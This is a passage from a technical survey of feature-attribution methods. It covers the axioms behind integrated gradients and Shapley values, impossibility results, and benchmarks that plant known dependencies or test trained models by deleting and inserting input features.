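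In the corresponding theorem for integrated gradients, Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that path methods are the only methods that satisfy completeness, dummy, linearity and implementation invariance, citing a 2004 theorem by Eric Friedman about sharing costs. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) showed in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that the claim is false as stated. Friedman assumed that the total cost never falls when somebody demands more and that nobody pays a negative share, but a network's output can fall when an input increases, so its attributions must sometimes be negative.

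Without those assumptions, a path may double back. In the earlier example, $x_1 x_2$, the path could go once round the square, from $(0,0)$ through $(1,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(0,1)$ back to $(0,0)$, and then through $(1,0)$ to $(1,1)$. The credits are then $-1$ for $x_1$ and 2 for $x_2$. They satisfy completeness, but the credit for $x_1$ is absurd, because raising $x_1$ never lowers the product.

Lundstrom and colleagues repair the claim by adding an axiom, *non-decreasing positivity*: if $f$ never falls as features move from their baseline values towards their actual ones, no feature may receive negative credit. Every method that satisfies the enlarged list of axioms is then an average over paths that never double back. They found the same gap in a uniqueness claim by Sundararajan and Najmi and closed it with the same axiom. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution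 Method* (2023) later offered further sets of axioms that single out integrated gradients.

We still have to choose among averages over paths. Averaging the credits over every order in which features can switch from baseline to input gives the Shapley value for a fixed baseline, which Sundararajan and Najmi call Baseline Shapley. It agrees with integrated gradients on $x_1 x_2$ but not on $\min(x_1, x_2)$. Along the straight line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,3)$, $x_1$ is the smaller value, so integrated gradients gives the credits $(1, 0)$. Baseline Shapley gives $(0.5, 0.5)$, because whichever feature switches last produces the whole change. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

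Sundararajan and Najmi trace the difference to a single axiom on each side. Both methods satisfy linearity, dummy, symmetry and a requirement that units shouldn't matter, so that a temperature gets the same credit in Celsius as in Fahrenheit. Two more requirements separate them:

- *Proportionality* singles out integrated gradients. If the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, credits must be proportional to the features' values. For $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at $(5, 1)$, integrated gradients gives 180 and 36, a ratio of five to one. Baseline Shapley gives 170 and 46.
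- *Demand monotonicity* singles out Baseline Shapley. If $f$ never falls as a feature rises, that feature's credit must not fall either. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with $x_2 = 1$, raising $x_1$ from 0.9 to 1.1 cuts its integrated-gradients credit from 0.9 to 0. Its Baseline Shapley credit rises from 0.45 to 0.5.

Few people who use attributions have a firm opinion about either requirement, so the theorems replace a dispute about methods with a dispute about axioms that is more precise but equally open.

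### Axioms for the game or for the model

The Shapley theorem also doesn't specify how to build $v$, a function of sets of players, from the model. The marginal and conditional versions both satisfy every axiom, but they build $v$ differently, which caused the trouble with the copied feature. In the conditional $v$, the two features are interchangeable, so the symmetry axiom requires equal credits. In the marginal $v$, adding $x_2$ never changes the value, so the dummy axiom requires zero credit for $x_2$.

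Janzing and colleagues discuss this as an apparent paradox, since the Shapley value satisfies the dummy axiom yet gives credit to a feature the model ignores. This happens because $x_2$ is a dummy in $f$ but not in the conditional $v$. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) proves uniqueness for models, but only after fixing a map from each set of present features to an actual input. Because the standard axioms constrain only $v$, *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) proposes new ones that connect the explanation directly to the model and the data distribution.

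The function $f = x_1 x_2$ at $(1,1)$ shows how much this choice matters. The data are the same as before, with both features 0 in half the cases and 1 in the other half.

| What replaces the absent features | Credits | Total |
|---|---|---|
| the baseline $(0,0)$ | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |
| values from one randomly drawn case | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.5 |
| each value from a separately drawn case | (0.375, 0.375) | 0.75 |
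| values from cases that match the present features | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.5 |

Completeness holds in every row, but the attributions add up to different totals because the output with no features present is 0, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5 in the four rows. Even people who agree to ignore correlations with the present features still have to choose between the second and third rows.

Sundararajan and Najmi prefer a fixed baseline, partly because the person explaining a decision can adapt it to the user. For example, a rejected loan applicant can't change their age, so the explainer can choose a baseline with the same age. Age then gets no credit, and the explanation focuses on things the applicant can change. They concede that choosing a baseline takes effort and that sometimes no choice is compelling.

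Their case against conditional values is partly practical. If no other case in the data shares any of an applicant's exact values, knowing any single feature identifies the applicant. The first feature in the order then gets all the credit, and averaging over orders gives every feature the same amount, regardless of the model. Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a linear model that used only three of ten features to data on 442 diabetes patients. Conditional values gave credit to the other seven, and a tiny amount of noise in the data would have made all ten credits identical. Counting nearby values as matches reduces the problem, but the credits then depend on how close values must be to count as a match.

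I find another of their complaints, that conditional values violate linearity, less convincing, because the discrepancy in their example comes from changing the list of players. The two models are $y^2$ and $x$, and the case to explain is a rare one with $x = y = 5$. Otherwise $x$ is 1, and $y$ is equally often 1 or 2. If only the features in a model's formula are players, $y$ gets 22.5 from $y^2$ and nothing from $x$, but 13.25 from $y^2 + x$. If both features are always players, $y$ gets 11.25 from $y^2$ and 2 from $x$, which add up to 13.25.

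### Should absent features respect the correlations?

Janzing and colleagues derive marginal values from the meaning of an intervention. Suppose we set some of a program's inputs by hand. This doesn't alter the distribution of the other inputs, so the expected output is

$$\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})],$$

where $do$ marks a value that somebody sets rather than observes. The right-hand side is the marginal $v(S)$. The derivation needs no knowledge of how the features influence one another in the world.

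Janzing and colleagues also defend marginal values against a complaint about symmetry. Sundararajan and Najmi consider $f = x_1 + x_2$ at $(2, 2)$, where each feature is independently 1 or 2. If $x_1$ is 2 with probability $p$ and $x_2$ is 2 with probability $q$, the features receive credits of $1 - p$ and $1 - q$, although $f$ is symmetric in the two features. Janzing and colleagues think this is correct, since a value further from its average does more to explain why the output is unusual.

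Supporters of conditional values object that marginal values depend on impossible inputs. Chen and colleagues attribute this objection to Frye and co-authors. For example, nothing in training constrained a model's output for a person who is two metres tall and weighs ten kilograms, so that output may be arbitrary, yet it can affect the credits for real people.

Conditional values avoid such inputs but mix the features' credits. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with $f = x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$ at $(1,1,1)$, where every feature has mean 0 and variance 1. The marginal credits are $(1, 2, 3)$ regardless of how the features are correlated. If $x_2$ and $x_3$ have correlation 0.8, the conditional credits are $(1, 2.4, 2.6)$. Chen and colleagues welcome this mixing when searching for relevant genes, so they reject dummy as a universal requirement. They still recommend being true to the model for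 most applications.

More axioms can't reconcile the two positions. Implementation invariance applies to models that agree on every possible input. Somebody who cares only about realistic inputs might want to extend it to models that agree on every input that occurs. With the copied feature, $f = x_1$ and $g = x_2$ agree on every such input, so they would need the same credits. Dummy gives $x_2$ zero credit in $f$ and $x_1$ zero credit in $g$, so both credits would have to be zero in both models. But completeness requires them to add up to 0.5, so one of the three requirements has to be dropped.

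Other researchers change the axioms or the replacement rule to include causal knowledge. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) argues that the four standard axioms are often too restrictive for explaining models. *Causal Shapley Values* accounts for how changing one feature would change others in the world, and splits each feature's total effect into direct and indirect parts. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice between marginal and conditional values as controversial, and compares both on four prediction tasks with US census data.

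### What complete and linear attributions can't reveal

When features are independent, marginal and conditional Shapley values coincide, but the credits may still not help a user. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) considers a product of independent features that each average zero. Every feature gets an equal share of the output, whatever its value. If three features have the values 10, 1 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each feature gets a third. Yet raising the first feature by 1 increases the output to 1.1, while raising the last by 1 increases it to 11.

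*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a much more general result. In its setup, a user wants to know how the output would change if one feature moved slightly from its current value. For example, a loan applicant might ask whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower the predicted risk. The user sees only the attribution and has to decide between two hypotheses, such as "rising" and "falling".

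The theorem has three conditions:

- *The method* is complete, and when a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, it gives each feature the credit it would get from its own function alone. Bilodeau and colleagues call the latter property linearity. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.
- *The feature* can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline puts some probability outside the neighbourhood in question.
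- *The class of possible models* includes models that behave in either of the two ways near the input and follow simple piecewise linear functions elsewhere. Moderately large networks built from ReLU units, which output $\max(0, z)$, can do this.

Let specificity be the probability that the user correctly keeps the first hypothesis, and sensitivity the probability that the user correctly switches to the second, each for the least favourable model. Under these conditions,

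$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \leq 1.$$

A user who ignores the attribution and flips a coin already reaches a sum of 1.

The proof constructs models that differ in exactly the behaviour the user asks about but have the same attribution. For example, three models might each have one feature, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. Model A returns $x$. Model B rises from 0 to 1.2 at $x = 0.8$ and then falls, passing through 1 at $x = 1$. Model C rises from 0 to 1 at $x = 0.8$ and stays there. Completeness fixes the feature's credit at $f(1) - f(0)$, which is 1 for all three models, although near the input A is rising, B is falling and C is flat. Changing a model far from the input can also give the feature any other credit without affecting the model's behaviour near the input. With more features, the proof uses models that respond to only one of them, so the others get zero credit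 and the full attributions still match.

This rules out some common inferences. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on patients' hazard ratio. In general, a value of zero doesn't show that a feature has no effect, and a positive value doesn't show that increasing the feature would increase the output.

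SHAP and integrated gradients meet both of the theorem's requirements, so the theorem doesn't show that the axioms contradict one another. Sarpong and Commey nevertheless describe it as proving that no method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements. A defender of integrated gradients can also reply that a credit of 1 is right for model B, because moving from 0 to 1 raised its output by 1. But that number can't be used to answer a question about how the model behaves near 1.

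The bound is for the worst-case model, so it doesn't show how often attributions mislead in practice. To address this, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for the simple models $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, certain baselines give attributions the wrong sign between a quarter and half of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image. For 20 test cases per dataset, they varied single features by up to 10% of their range and recorded how the output responded. They then checked whether attributions predicted the direction of the response and whether they predicted unusually large responses.

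SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than chance in almost all of these experiments. Plain gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat chance on images. The local methods had an advantage because the questions concerned small changes near the input. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for small enough changes the gradient always shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature, while complete and linear methods can still fail.

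Their own recommendation is to state the question precisely and then query the model. Suppose the question is whether an output that should stay at zero instead reaches at least $\varepsilon$ somewhere as a feature moves by up to $\delta$. If the output can't change faster than $L$ per unit of the feature, it must differ from zero over a whole stretch of values, and random queries will soon land there. With $n$ queries, their test never raises a false alarm and detects a real dependence with probability

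$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

For $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five queries give a detection rate of 92%. But the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries for ten pixels that might contain a watermark.

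## The view that known truths can be built into data and models

Some researchers test attribution methods by building a dependence into data or a model, so that they know in advance which features matter, and then checking whether a method finds them. Such a dependence is a *planted truth*. The test is like checking a new thermometer in melting ice, where the correct reading is known, before using it on anything else.

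The case for these tests starts from the fact that attribution methods claim to work for a whole class of models. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, write this claim as

$$M\bigl(\mathcal{A}(f, D),\, f,\, D\bigr) \geq \gamma \quad \text{for every } f \in \mathcal{F}.$$

Here $\mathcal{A}(f, D)$ is the method's attribution for model $f$ on data $D$, $M$ measures how well it matches the features that $f$ relies on, $\gamma$ is the passing score and $\mathcal{F}$ is the class of models. If the method scores below $\gamma$ on one model, the claim is false, but a pass on one model doesn't prove it. Problems with planted truths are also easier than real ones, so a method that fails on them will probably do no better elsewhere. We therefore have no reason to trust such a method on an ordinary model, where nobody would notice the failure.

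The weak point is $M$, because computing it requires knowing what $f$ relies on.

### Objects pasted into scenes

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, ask only whether a feature matters more to one model than to another, not exactly how important it is. They cut objects such as dogs and backpacks out of one photo collection and pasted them into scenes from another, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. They made 1,000 images for each combination of ten kinds of object and ten kinds of scene, or 100,000 in total. They then trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene.

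Removing the objects cut the object network's accuracy from 91.1% to 9.7%, which is about chance. The scene network's accuracy rose from 94.0% to 95.5%. An attribution method should therefore give a pasted dog more credit in the object network than in the scene network.

Yang and Kim also varied how much a dog mattered. When dogs appeared only in bamboo forests, removing the dog cut a scene network's accuracy on those forests from 97% to 78%. When dogs appeared in all ten scenes, removing the dog cut accuracy only from 95% to 93%.

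They scored the methods in three ways:

- *Contrast between models.* How much more credit do the objects get in the object network than in the scene network? The best methods were TCAV, which measures a network's sensitivity to a concept defined by example images, and GradCAM, which produces a coarse heat map from a network's last convolutional layer.
- *Contrast between inputs.* In how many images does the scene network's dog get less credit than the piece of scene it covers? GradCAM and the plain gradient did best.
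- *Stability.* Yang and Kim adjusted a dog-shaped patch until adding it to an image barely changed the network's output, and checked whether the credit for that region changed by less than 10%. Most methods gave the patch much more credit in over 80% of images. GradCAM and the plain gradient were the exceptions.

The plain gradient did well on the last two tests but poorly on the first, so even one benchmark doesn't identify a single best method. The stability test also depends on how a patch's contribution is defined. A patch can leave the output unchanged because some of its pixels raise the score by 3 and others lower it by 3. Integrated gradients, the path method from the previous section, can report both effects correctly. But Yang and Kim kept only positive credits, so the patch would appear to have contributed 3 rather than 0.

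### Labels assigned by coin toss

Zhou and colleagues object that a network can always recognise a bamboo forest by its bamboo, even if a dog in the image also indicates the scene. Yang and Kim's network still recognised 78% of the forests without the dog, so nobody knows how much the dog contributed to the prediction in any particular image.

They remedied this by making the other clues useless. They took photographs of two similar bird species and assigned each photograph a new label by coin toss. They then altered every image with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark or blurring part of it. The species no longer predicts the label, so a network that ignores the alteration would average only 50% accuracy. With 200 test images, its chance of reaching 95% is below one in $10^{40}$.

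In this test, credit should go to the region that the alteration affects, whether or not the image contains the alteration. A network can recognise a negative image by its missing watermark, so it is correct to credit the corner where the watermark would have been. Zhou and colleagues point out that earlier benchmarks often overlooked this and may have marked correct attributions as wrong.

They trained 100 networks and tested five attribution methods on the 70 that exceeded 95% accuracy. SHAP did best, putting an average of 69% of its credit in the altered region, which covered 40% of the image. Credit assigned at random would put 40% there, so SHAP got about halfway from random to perfect. It detected watermarks more reliably the more visible they were, although people need attribution methods most for artefacts they can't easily see.

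The same trick works for text. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels and changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. A network with over 97% accuracy put 8.6% of its attention weights on the articles, which made up 7.9% of the words. (Attention weights determine how much each word contributes to the network's summary of the sentence, and some researchers read them as attributions.)

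### Networks with weights set by hand

Forcing a network to use a planted region doesn't determine which parts of the region it uses. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on images with informative objects in the centre and at the edge, and it reached 100% training accuracy while ignoring the central ones. A benchmark that counted every informative object as important would penalise a method for correctly giving the central objects no credit.

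They therefore set the weights themselves. Their main network looks at an image with patches of several colours and reports which colour covers the most pixels. It starts from a small circuit that checks whether a whole number $x$ exceeds $i$:

$$I_{>i}(x) = \max\bigl(0,\ \max(0, x - i) - \max(0, x - i - 1)\bigr).$$

The function $I_{>i}$ returns 1 if $x > i$ and 0 otherwise. Subtracting $I_{>N}$ from $I_{>N-1}$ gives a unit that returns 1 only when $x = N$. Three such units check a pixel's red, green and blue values. The network adds their outputs and subtracts 2, which leaves 1 only if all three match the target colour. Later layers count the matching pixels. One version has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, about half as many parameters as a small standard image network.

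Every pixel in the coloured patches matters equally by design. Zhang and colleagues scored methods by a combination of precision (how much of the credit falls on those pixels) and recall (how fully the credit covers them), with a pass mark of 0.5.

Integrated gradients failed with a black baseline and passed with a baseline that matched the grey background. Occlusion, which covers parts of the image in turn, did the same. DeepSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for neural networks, found the right pixels but often confused those that supported the answer with those that counted against it. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's responses when segments of the image are hidden. It passed or failed depending on which program divided the image into segments. GradCAM passed only on a version of the test that ignored negative contributions and blurred the reference values to match its coarse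 maps.

DeepSHAP's confusion of signs is a clear error, since a yellow pixel can't count against yellow in this network. The result for integrated gradients is harder to interpret because the method is defined relative to a baseline. Zhang and colleagues call grey the true baseline because they designed the background to mean that nothing is there. If the network reacts to black, which never appears in its designed images, the background pixels help explain why its output differs from the output for a black image. Crediting them would then be correct relative to a black baseline, though not a grey one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that finding the proper baseline for a trained network remains difficult.

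Researchers can also use hand-set weights to check other tests. One popular test involves restoring pixels in order of their credit and watching the output rise. Zhang and colleagues made their network react erratically to unfamiliar colours, as trained networks often do. This test's ranking of methods then had a correlation of only 0.02 with the ranking from the known answer, compared with 0.42 without the erratic reactions.

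*XAI-Units* (2025) turns the approach into something like software unit tests. It pairs generated datasets with models that have known mechanisms, and each pair isolates one behaviour, such as an interaction between features or contributions that cancel out. When a method fails, its developers know which behaviour it can't handle.

### Reference values that resemble one method's formula

For a sufficiently simple model, the formula itself seems to supply the credits. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, use models that are sums of separate terms, such as

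$$F(x) = x_1 + e^{x_4} + \log(x_1 x_4) + \frac{x_4}{x_1}.$$

Each term's value is its true contribution. Two of these terms involve both $x_1$ and $x_4$, so the benchmark can't give each feature its own reference value. Instead, it adds up the credits a method gives to the two features and compares this sum with the sum of the terms.

Carmichael and Scheirer generated 2,000 such formulas with between 2 and 1,024 features. They also trained models with the same additive structure on real data. Errors grew with the number of features and interactions, and SHAP did best throughout. For an additive model of Boston house prices, SHAP's average error was 0.001 and LIME's was 0.709, where 0 means the credits have exactly the right proportions. Because the software sometimes failed, SHAP produced explanations for 91% of the synthetic models and LIME for only 39%, mostly the simpler ones. This made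 LIME look better on large models than it was.

Carmichael and Scheirer's reference values match SHAP's definition, although they say that checks of this kind avoid subjective definitions of the truth. By the axioms in the previous section, the marginal Shapley values from a term $f_j$ of the formula add up to $f_j(x) - \mathbb{E}[f_j(X)]$. To make SHAP comparable with the reference, Carmichael and Scheirer add the average $\mathbb{E}[f_j(X)]$ back, which gives $f_j(x)$, the reference value. Exact marginal Shapley values would therefore get a perfect score on every model in the benchmark.

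The benchmark is still a good test of SHAP's approximations, because SHAP's only errors there are estimation errors. But it is a poor way to compare SHAP with methods that define attributions differently. SHAPR, for example, estimates conditional Shapley values. In the synthetic data the features are independent, so the two definitions give the same values and SHAPR's larger errors come from estimation alone. In the Boston data the features are correlated, so SHAPR's error of 0.111 may come partly from estimating a different quantity.

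The formula doesn't even determine the contributions uniquely. We can rewrite $e^{x_1} + x_2$ as $(e^{x_1} - 1) + (x_2 + 1)$ without changing any output, but the contribution of $x_1$ at $x_1 = 0$ then changes from 1 to 0.

Linear models have the same problem in a simpler form. *OpenXAI* (2022), a widely used set of tests for tabular data, includes one that takes the coefficients of a logistic regression as the true attributions. These coefficients are exactly the gradient of the log odds. The plain gradient must therefore win this test, whatever the data. Suppose the log odds are $3x_1 + x_2$, the input is $(1, 5)$ and the features' averages are $(1, 2)$:

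| What counts as a feature's contribution | Credits | Top feature |
|---|---|---|
| its coefficient | (3, 1) | $x_1$ |
| coefficient times value | (3, 5) | $x_2$ |
| coefficient times distance from the average | (0, 3) | $x_2$ |

The last row is the marginal Shapley value. If we treat the first row as the truth, even an exact calculation of the last row gives the wrong top feature. Carmichael and Scheirer criticise two earlier evaluations of LIME and SHAP for this mistake. SHAP reports contributions to the output rather than coefficients, and LIME reports coefficients for rescaled features, so neither should match the raw coefficients.

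Carmichael and Scheirer (2021), in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, raise a related objection to a benchmark by Guidotti that treats gradients as the true attributions for nonlinear formulas. A feature can have a negative slope but a positive contribution. For example, $x^2$ at $x = -2$ has a slope of $-4$ but contributes 4. The benchmark would therefore score a method that reports the contribution as having the wrong sign.

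Each of these reference values is a correct calculation of some quantity. A benchmark is circular when its reference values come from one method's definition and that method's success is then taken as evidence that it explains models better.

### The suppressor

Another group of researchers, led by Stefan Haufe, takes its reference values from the data. They think that existing benchmarks overlook a common kind of feature that can mislead people. Suppose one microphone records a voice $s$ together with a background hum $d$, and a second microphone records only the hum:

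$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d.$$

The task is to recover $s$, which is independent of $d$. The best model, $f = x_1 - x_2$, recovers the voice perfectly. It requires the second microphone's recording, $x_2$, even though that recording doesn't contain the voice. Statisticians call $x_2$ a *suppressor* because it has no relationship with the target on its own but helps a model remove noise from another feature. Background pixels in a photograph can be suppressors because they contain information about the lighting, which can help a network recognize the object.

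In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) count a feature as important only if it has a statistical association with the target or is connected to it by construction. Under this rule, any credit given to $x_2$ is a false positive. People who want to explain the model would count the same credit as correct, because unplugging the second microphone changes the model's output.

Let $s = 1$ and $d = 2$, so the input is $(3, 2)$ and the output is 1. If both signals average zero, the marginal Shapley values are $(3, -2)$. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives the same credits. Compare them with a method that gives all the credit to $x_1$:

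| Attribution | If only $x_1$ is important | If both features are important |
|---|---|---|
| $(3, -2)$ | 40% of the credit is false | no error |
| $(1, 0)$ | no error | misses $x_2$ |

The benchmark's designers decide the winner when they write down the list of important features, before anybody runs a method.

Conditional Shapley values don't satisfy the rule either. Suppose $s$ and $d$ have the same distribution. Somebody who knows only that $x_1 = 3$ should then estimate the voice at 1.5, half of $x_1$. Learning that $x_2 = 2$ lowers the estimate to 1, but learning $x_2$ first doesn't change the estimate. Averaged over the two orders, $x_2$ gets $-0.25$ and $x_1$ gets 1.25, so a sixth of the credit is still false by the group's rule. Clark and colleagues therefore use a definition that differs from both versions of the Shapley value.

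The test images are 64 by 64 pixels and contain T-shaped and L-shaped blocks like those in Tetris. Four ways of combining the shapes with three kinds of background gave twelve datasets of 40,000 images each. In the simplest, a network has to tell a T near the top left from an L near the bottom right. Only pixels where the shapes can appear count as important. In one kind of background the noise is smooth, so a network can use pixels outside a shape to estimate the noise underneath it, which makes those pixels suppressors.

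Clark and colleagues compared sixteen methods on three types of model. None was best overall. Most did worse when the noise was smooth, as the researchers had predicted. In two of the four tasks with smooth noise, nearly every method did worse than a simple filter that finds edges in the image without using the model.

An attribution method could score below the edge filter because it describes the model accurately, so the comparison may be less damning than it seems. The simplest model, a logistic regression, reached 89.7% accuracy with unstructured noise but 100% with smooth noise, where Clark and colleagues had made the shapes fainter. It probably used the surrounding pixels to subtract the noise. If so, the benchmark marks as false some of the attribution given to pixels the model used.

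One of the tasks also raises a problem for the rule. Every image in this task contains both shapes, each either lighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether the two match. A light T is equally common in both classes, so the T alone carries no information about the class, just as $x_2$ alone carries none about the voice. Yet the benchmark counts the pixels of both shapes as important. The justification has to rest on the phrase "by construction", since the designers used the shapes to define the classes, whereas the background only helps in reading the shapes. This distinction is reasonable, but it concerns how the data were made, and nobody can find it from associations between single features and the target.

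Haufe's group has also built a public contest around this definition. Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *EXACT*, describe a prototype platform where researchers submit the code of an attribution method. The platform runs the method on hidden test images and places it on a leaderboard. It has the main parts of the common task framework, including hidden reference values, which come from the process that generated the data. Clark and colleagues say that the models should ideally learn only from the important pixels. They acknowledge that in practice the models also use suppressors, and a method that accurately reported this use would lose points.

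They defend the choice by appealing to what people expect from an explanation. A doctor who sees a highlighted region in a brain scan may conclude that it is related to the disease. If the network uses that region only to correct for brightness, the conclusion is false. They also criticise OpenXAI and similar toolkits for relying on faithfulness tests, which can reward methods for crediting suppressors. These are good reasons to warn a doctor about suppressors, but weaker reasons to hide them from an engineer, who needs to know that the voice recovery will fail if the second microphone breaks. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues side with the engineer in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*.

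### Do the benchmarks agree?

The benchmarks don't produce a single ranking of methods. SHAP did best in two of them, but Carmichael and Scheirer's reference values match its definition, and Yang and Kim didn't test it. GradCAM was among the best methods in Yang and Kim's tests but did worse than SHAP on the altered bird photographs. LIME did badly on additive formulas but passed AttributionLab's test when used with the right segmentation program. Integrated gradients highlighted the dog-shaped patch that barely affected the output, and passed or failed on the hand-built network depending on the baseline.

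These comparisons are loose, because "SHAP" and "LIME" refer to different programs on tables and images, and each benchmark has its own scoring rule. Still, some of the disagreement comes from how the benchmarks were designed. PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which were proposed partly to deal with suppressors, are meant to learn the complete pattern that separates the classes. They did best on the task where every image contains both shapes, since the complete pattern was the reference answer, and worse when the shapes' positions varied.

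### Failures that count under most definitions

Defenders of planted truths can reply that some failures don't depend on these disputes. Zhou and colleagues note that LIME and SHAP define attribution differently, but that an explanation from either would be undeniably bad if it highlighted features the model ignores.

There are exceptions, such as conditional Shapley values, which by design give credit to an ignored feature that is correlated with a used one, as in the example of the copied feature. But a benchmark can be designed to avoid such exceptions. In the test with random labels, the watermark is independent of the bird. If a network relies only on the watermark, the bird gets no credit under any of the three definitions, even though they disagree about copied features and suppressors. It gets none under the marginal definition because changing it doesn't affect the output, none under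 the conditional definition because it gives no information about the watermark, and none under Haufe's rule because it has no connection with the label.

This makes SHAP's result on the bird photographs more informative than its rank. SHAP put 31% of its credit outside the altered region on average, and exact Shapley values would put none there if the network ignored those pixels. Either the program estimates Shapley values badly, or the networks weren't ignoring the birds. Zhou and colleagues argue that the birds had little influence, because the networks made errors on fewer than 5% of images. However, a bird can change a network's score slightly without changing its answer, and accuracy doesn't measure this. Hand-set weights rule out such influence, so DeepSHAP's confusion of signs in AttributionLab is less ambiguous evidence.

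Zhou and colleagues recommend running such a test before explaining a real model. Developers train a model that has to rely on a known feature, then check that their chosen method finds it. This can expose a bad estimator or a programming error even if no one else shares the developers' definition of attribution.

The same test can't be used to choose between definitions, because it works by making the definitions agree. Zhou and colleagues ran into this limit when they stopped assigning labels entirely at random. If each photograph keeps its original label with probability $r$, the bird becomes informative again when $r$ is above one half, and a network can use both the bird and the watermark. They write that no standard definition settles how much credit the watermark then deserves, and they use the Shapley value.

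Zhou and colleagues treat the watermark and the bird as two players whose joint score is the network's accuracy. For a perfect network, the watermark's share is at least $1.5 - r$, so with $r = 0.8$ it should get at least 70% of the credit. Many attributions fell outside this range, including many of SHAP's, and Zhou and colleagues find it worrying that methods conflict with such widely accepted axioms. But the range comes from dividing the network's accuracy over a whole dataset, whereas SHAP divides the network's output for a single image. A SHAP attribution can therefore fall outside the range even if it is calculated correctly.

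## The view that the trained model itself should be tested by intervention

A planted watermark shows whether an attribution method works on a model built for the test, but not whether it is right about a model that a bank or a hospital already uses. Many researchers therefore experiment directly on the model in use. Anyone who can run a trained model can change its input and see how the output changes, which makes it possible to test a claim about which features the model uses. If an attribution gives most of the credit to a goldfish's fins, an experimenter can paint over the fins in the image and see whether the network still recognises a goldfish.

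Such a test needs no reference values and no opinion about which inputs the network should use. *RISE* (2018), which introduced two popular tests of this kind, argues that human judgement can't show whether an explanation reflects how the network makes its decisions. The same approach works for internal components, as in the earlier example of the attention head.

The law can also require explanations to describe the model accurately. A US lender that refuses an application must state its principal reasons, and official guidance requires these reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender scored (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*).

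### Deletion and insertion

The *deletion* test turns an attribution for an image into a curve:

1. Rank the pixels from most to least credit.
2. Replace the top few per cent with a neutral value, such as black or an average colour, and record the probability that the network still gives to the original class.
3. Continue down the ranking until no original pixels remain.
4. Plot the probability against the fraction of pixels removed, and measure the area under the curve.

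A small area is good because it means the probability fell early. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) mentions an example from *RISE* in which covering about 4% of the pixels changed the classification.

The *insertion* test instead starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels with the most credit first, so a larger area under the curve is better. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) extends both tests from classifiers to object detectors by tracking how closely the output matches the original detection.

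The two tests can disagree even on a tiny model. Suppose four features are all present, and removing one sets it to zero:

$$f = 0.6\,(x_1 \text{ OR } x_2) + 0.4\,(x_3 \text{ AND } x_4).$$

Each bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Here are the curves for two rankings:

| Ranking | Output during deletion | Area | Output during insertion | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_3, x_1, x_2, x_4$ | 1, 0.6, 0.6, 0, 0 | 0.425 | 0, 0, 0.6, 0.6, 1 | 0.425 |
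| $x_1, x_3, x_4, x_2$ | 1, 1, 0.6, 0.6, 0 | 0.675 | 0, 0.6, 0.6, 1, 1 | 0.675 |

The ranking that starts with $x_3$ does better on deletion and worse on insertion. Deleting $x_3$ immediately lowers the output, but inserting it has no effect until $x_4$ is also present. Inserting $x_1$ raises the output on its own, but $x_2$ can make up for its deletion.

Shanklin and colleagues think that such conflicts arise because attributions are ambiguous. "These features matter" can mean that the prediction depends on the features or that they are enough to support it. Researchers who work with text test the first reading with *comprehensiveness* and the second with *sufficiency*. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, and they conclude that researchers have to justify their choice of test by what people will use the explanation for.

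For images, *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) argues that deletion is preferable to insertion because its first steps stay close to the real image, whereas insertion starts from a black one. It also notes that deletion favours attributions concentrated on a small region, and insertion favours more diffuse ones.

### Infidelity and two sufficient reasons

Deletion and insertion use only the order of the credits. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, propose a score that also uses their sizes. Let $I$ be a random change that the experimenter subtracts from the input $x$. The *infidelity* of an attribution $\phi$ is

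$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(I^{\top}\phi - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

The term $I^{\top}\phi$ is the change in output predicted from the credits, and the inner bracket is the actual change. A low score means that the predictions are accurate for the kinds of input change the experimenter chose.

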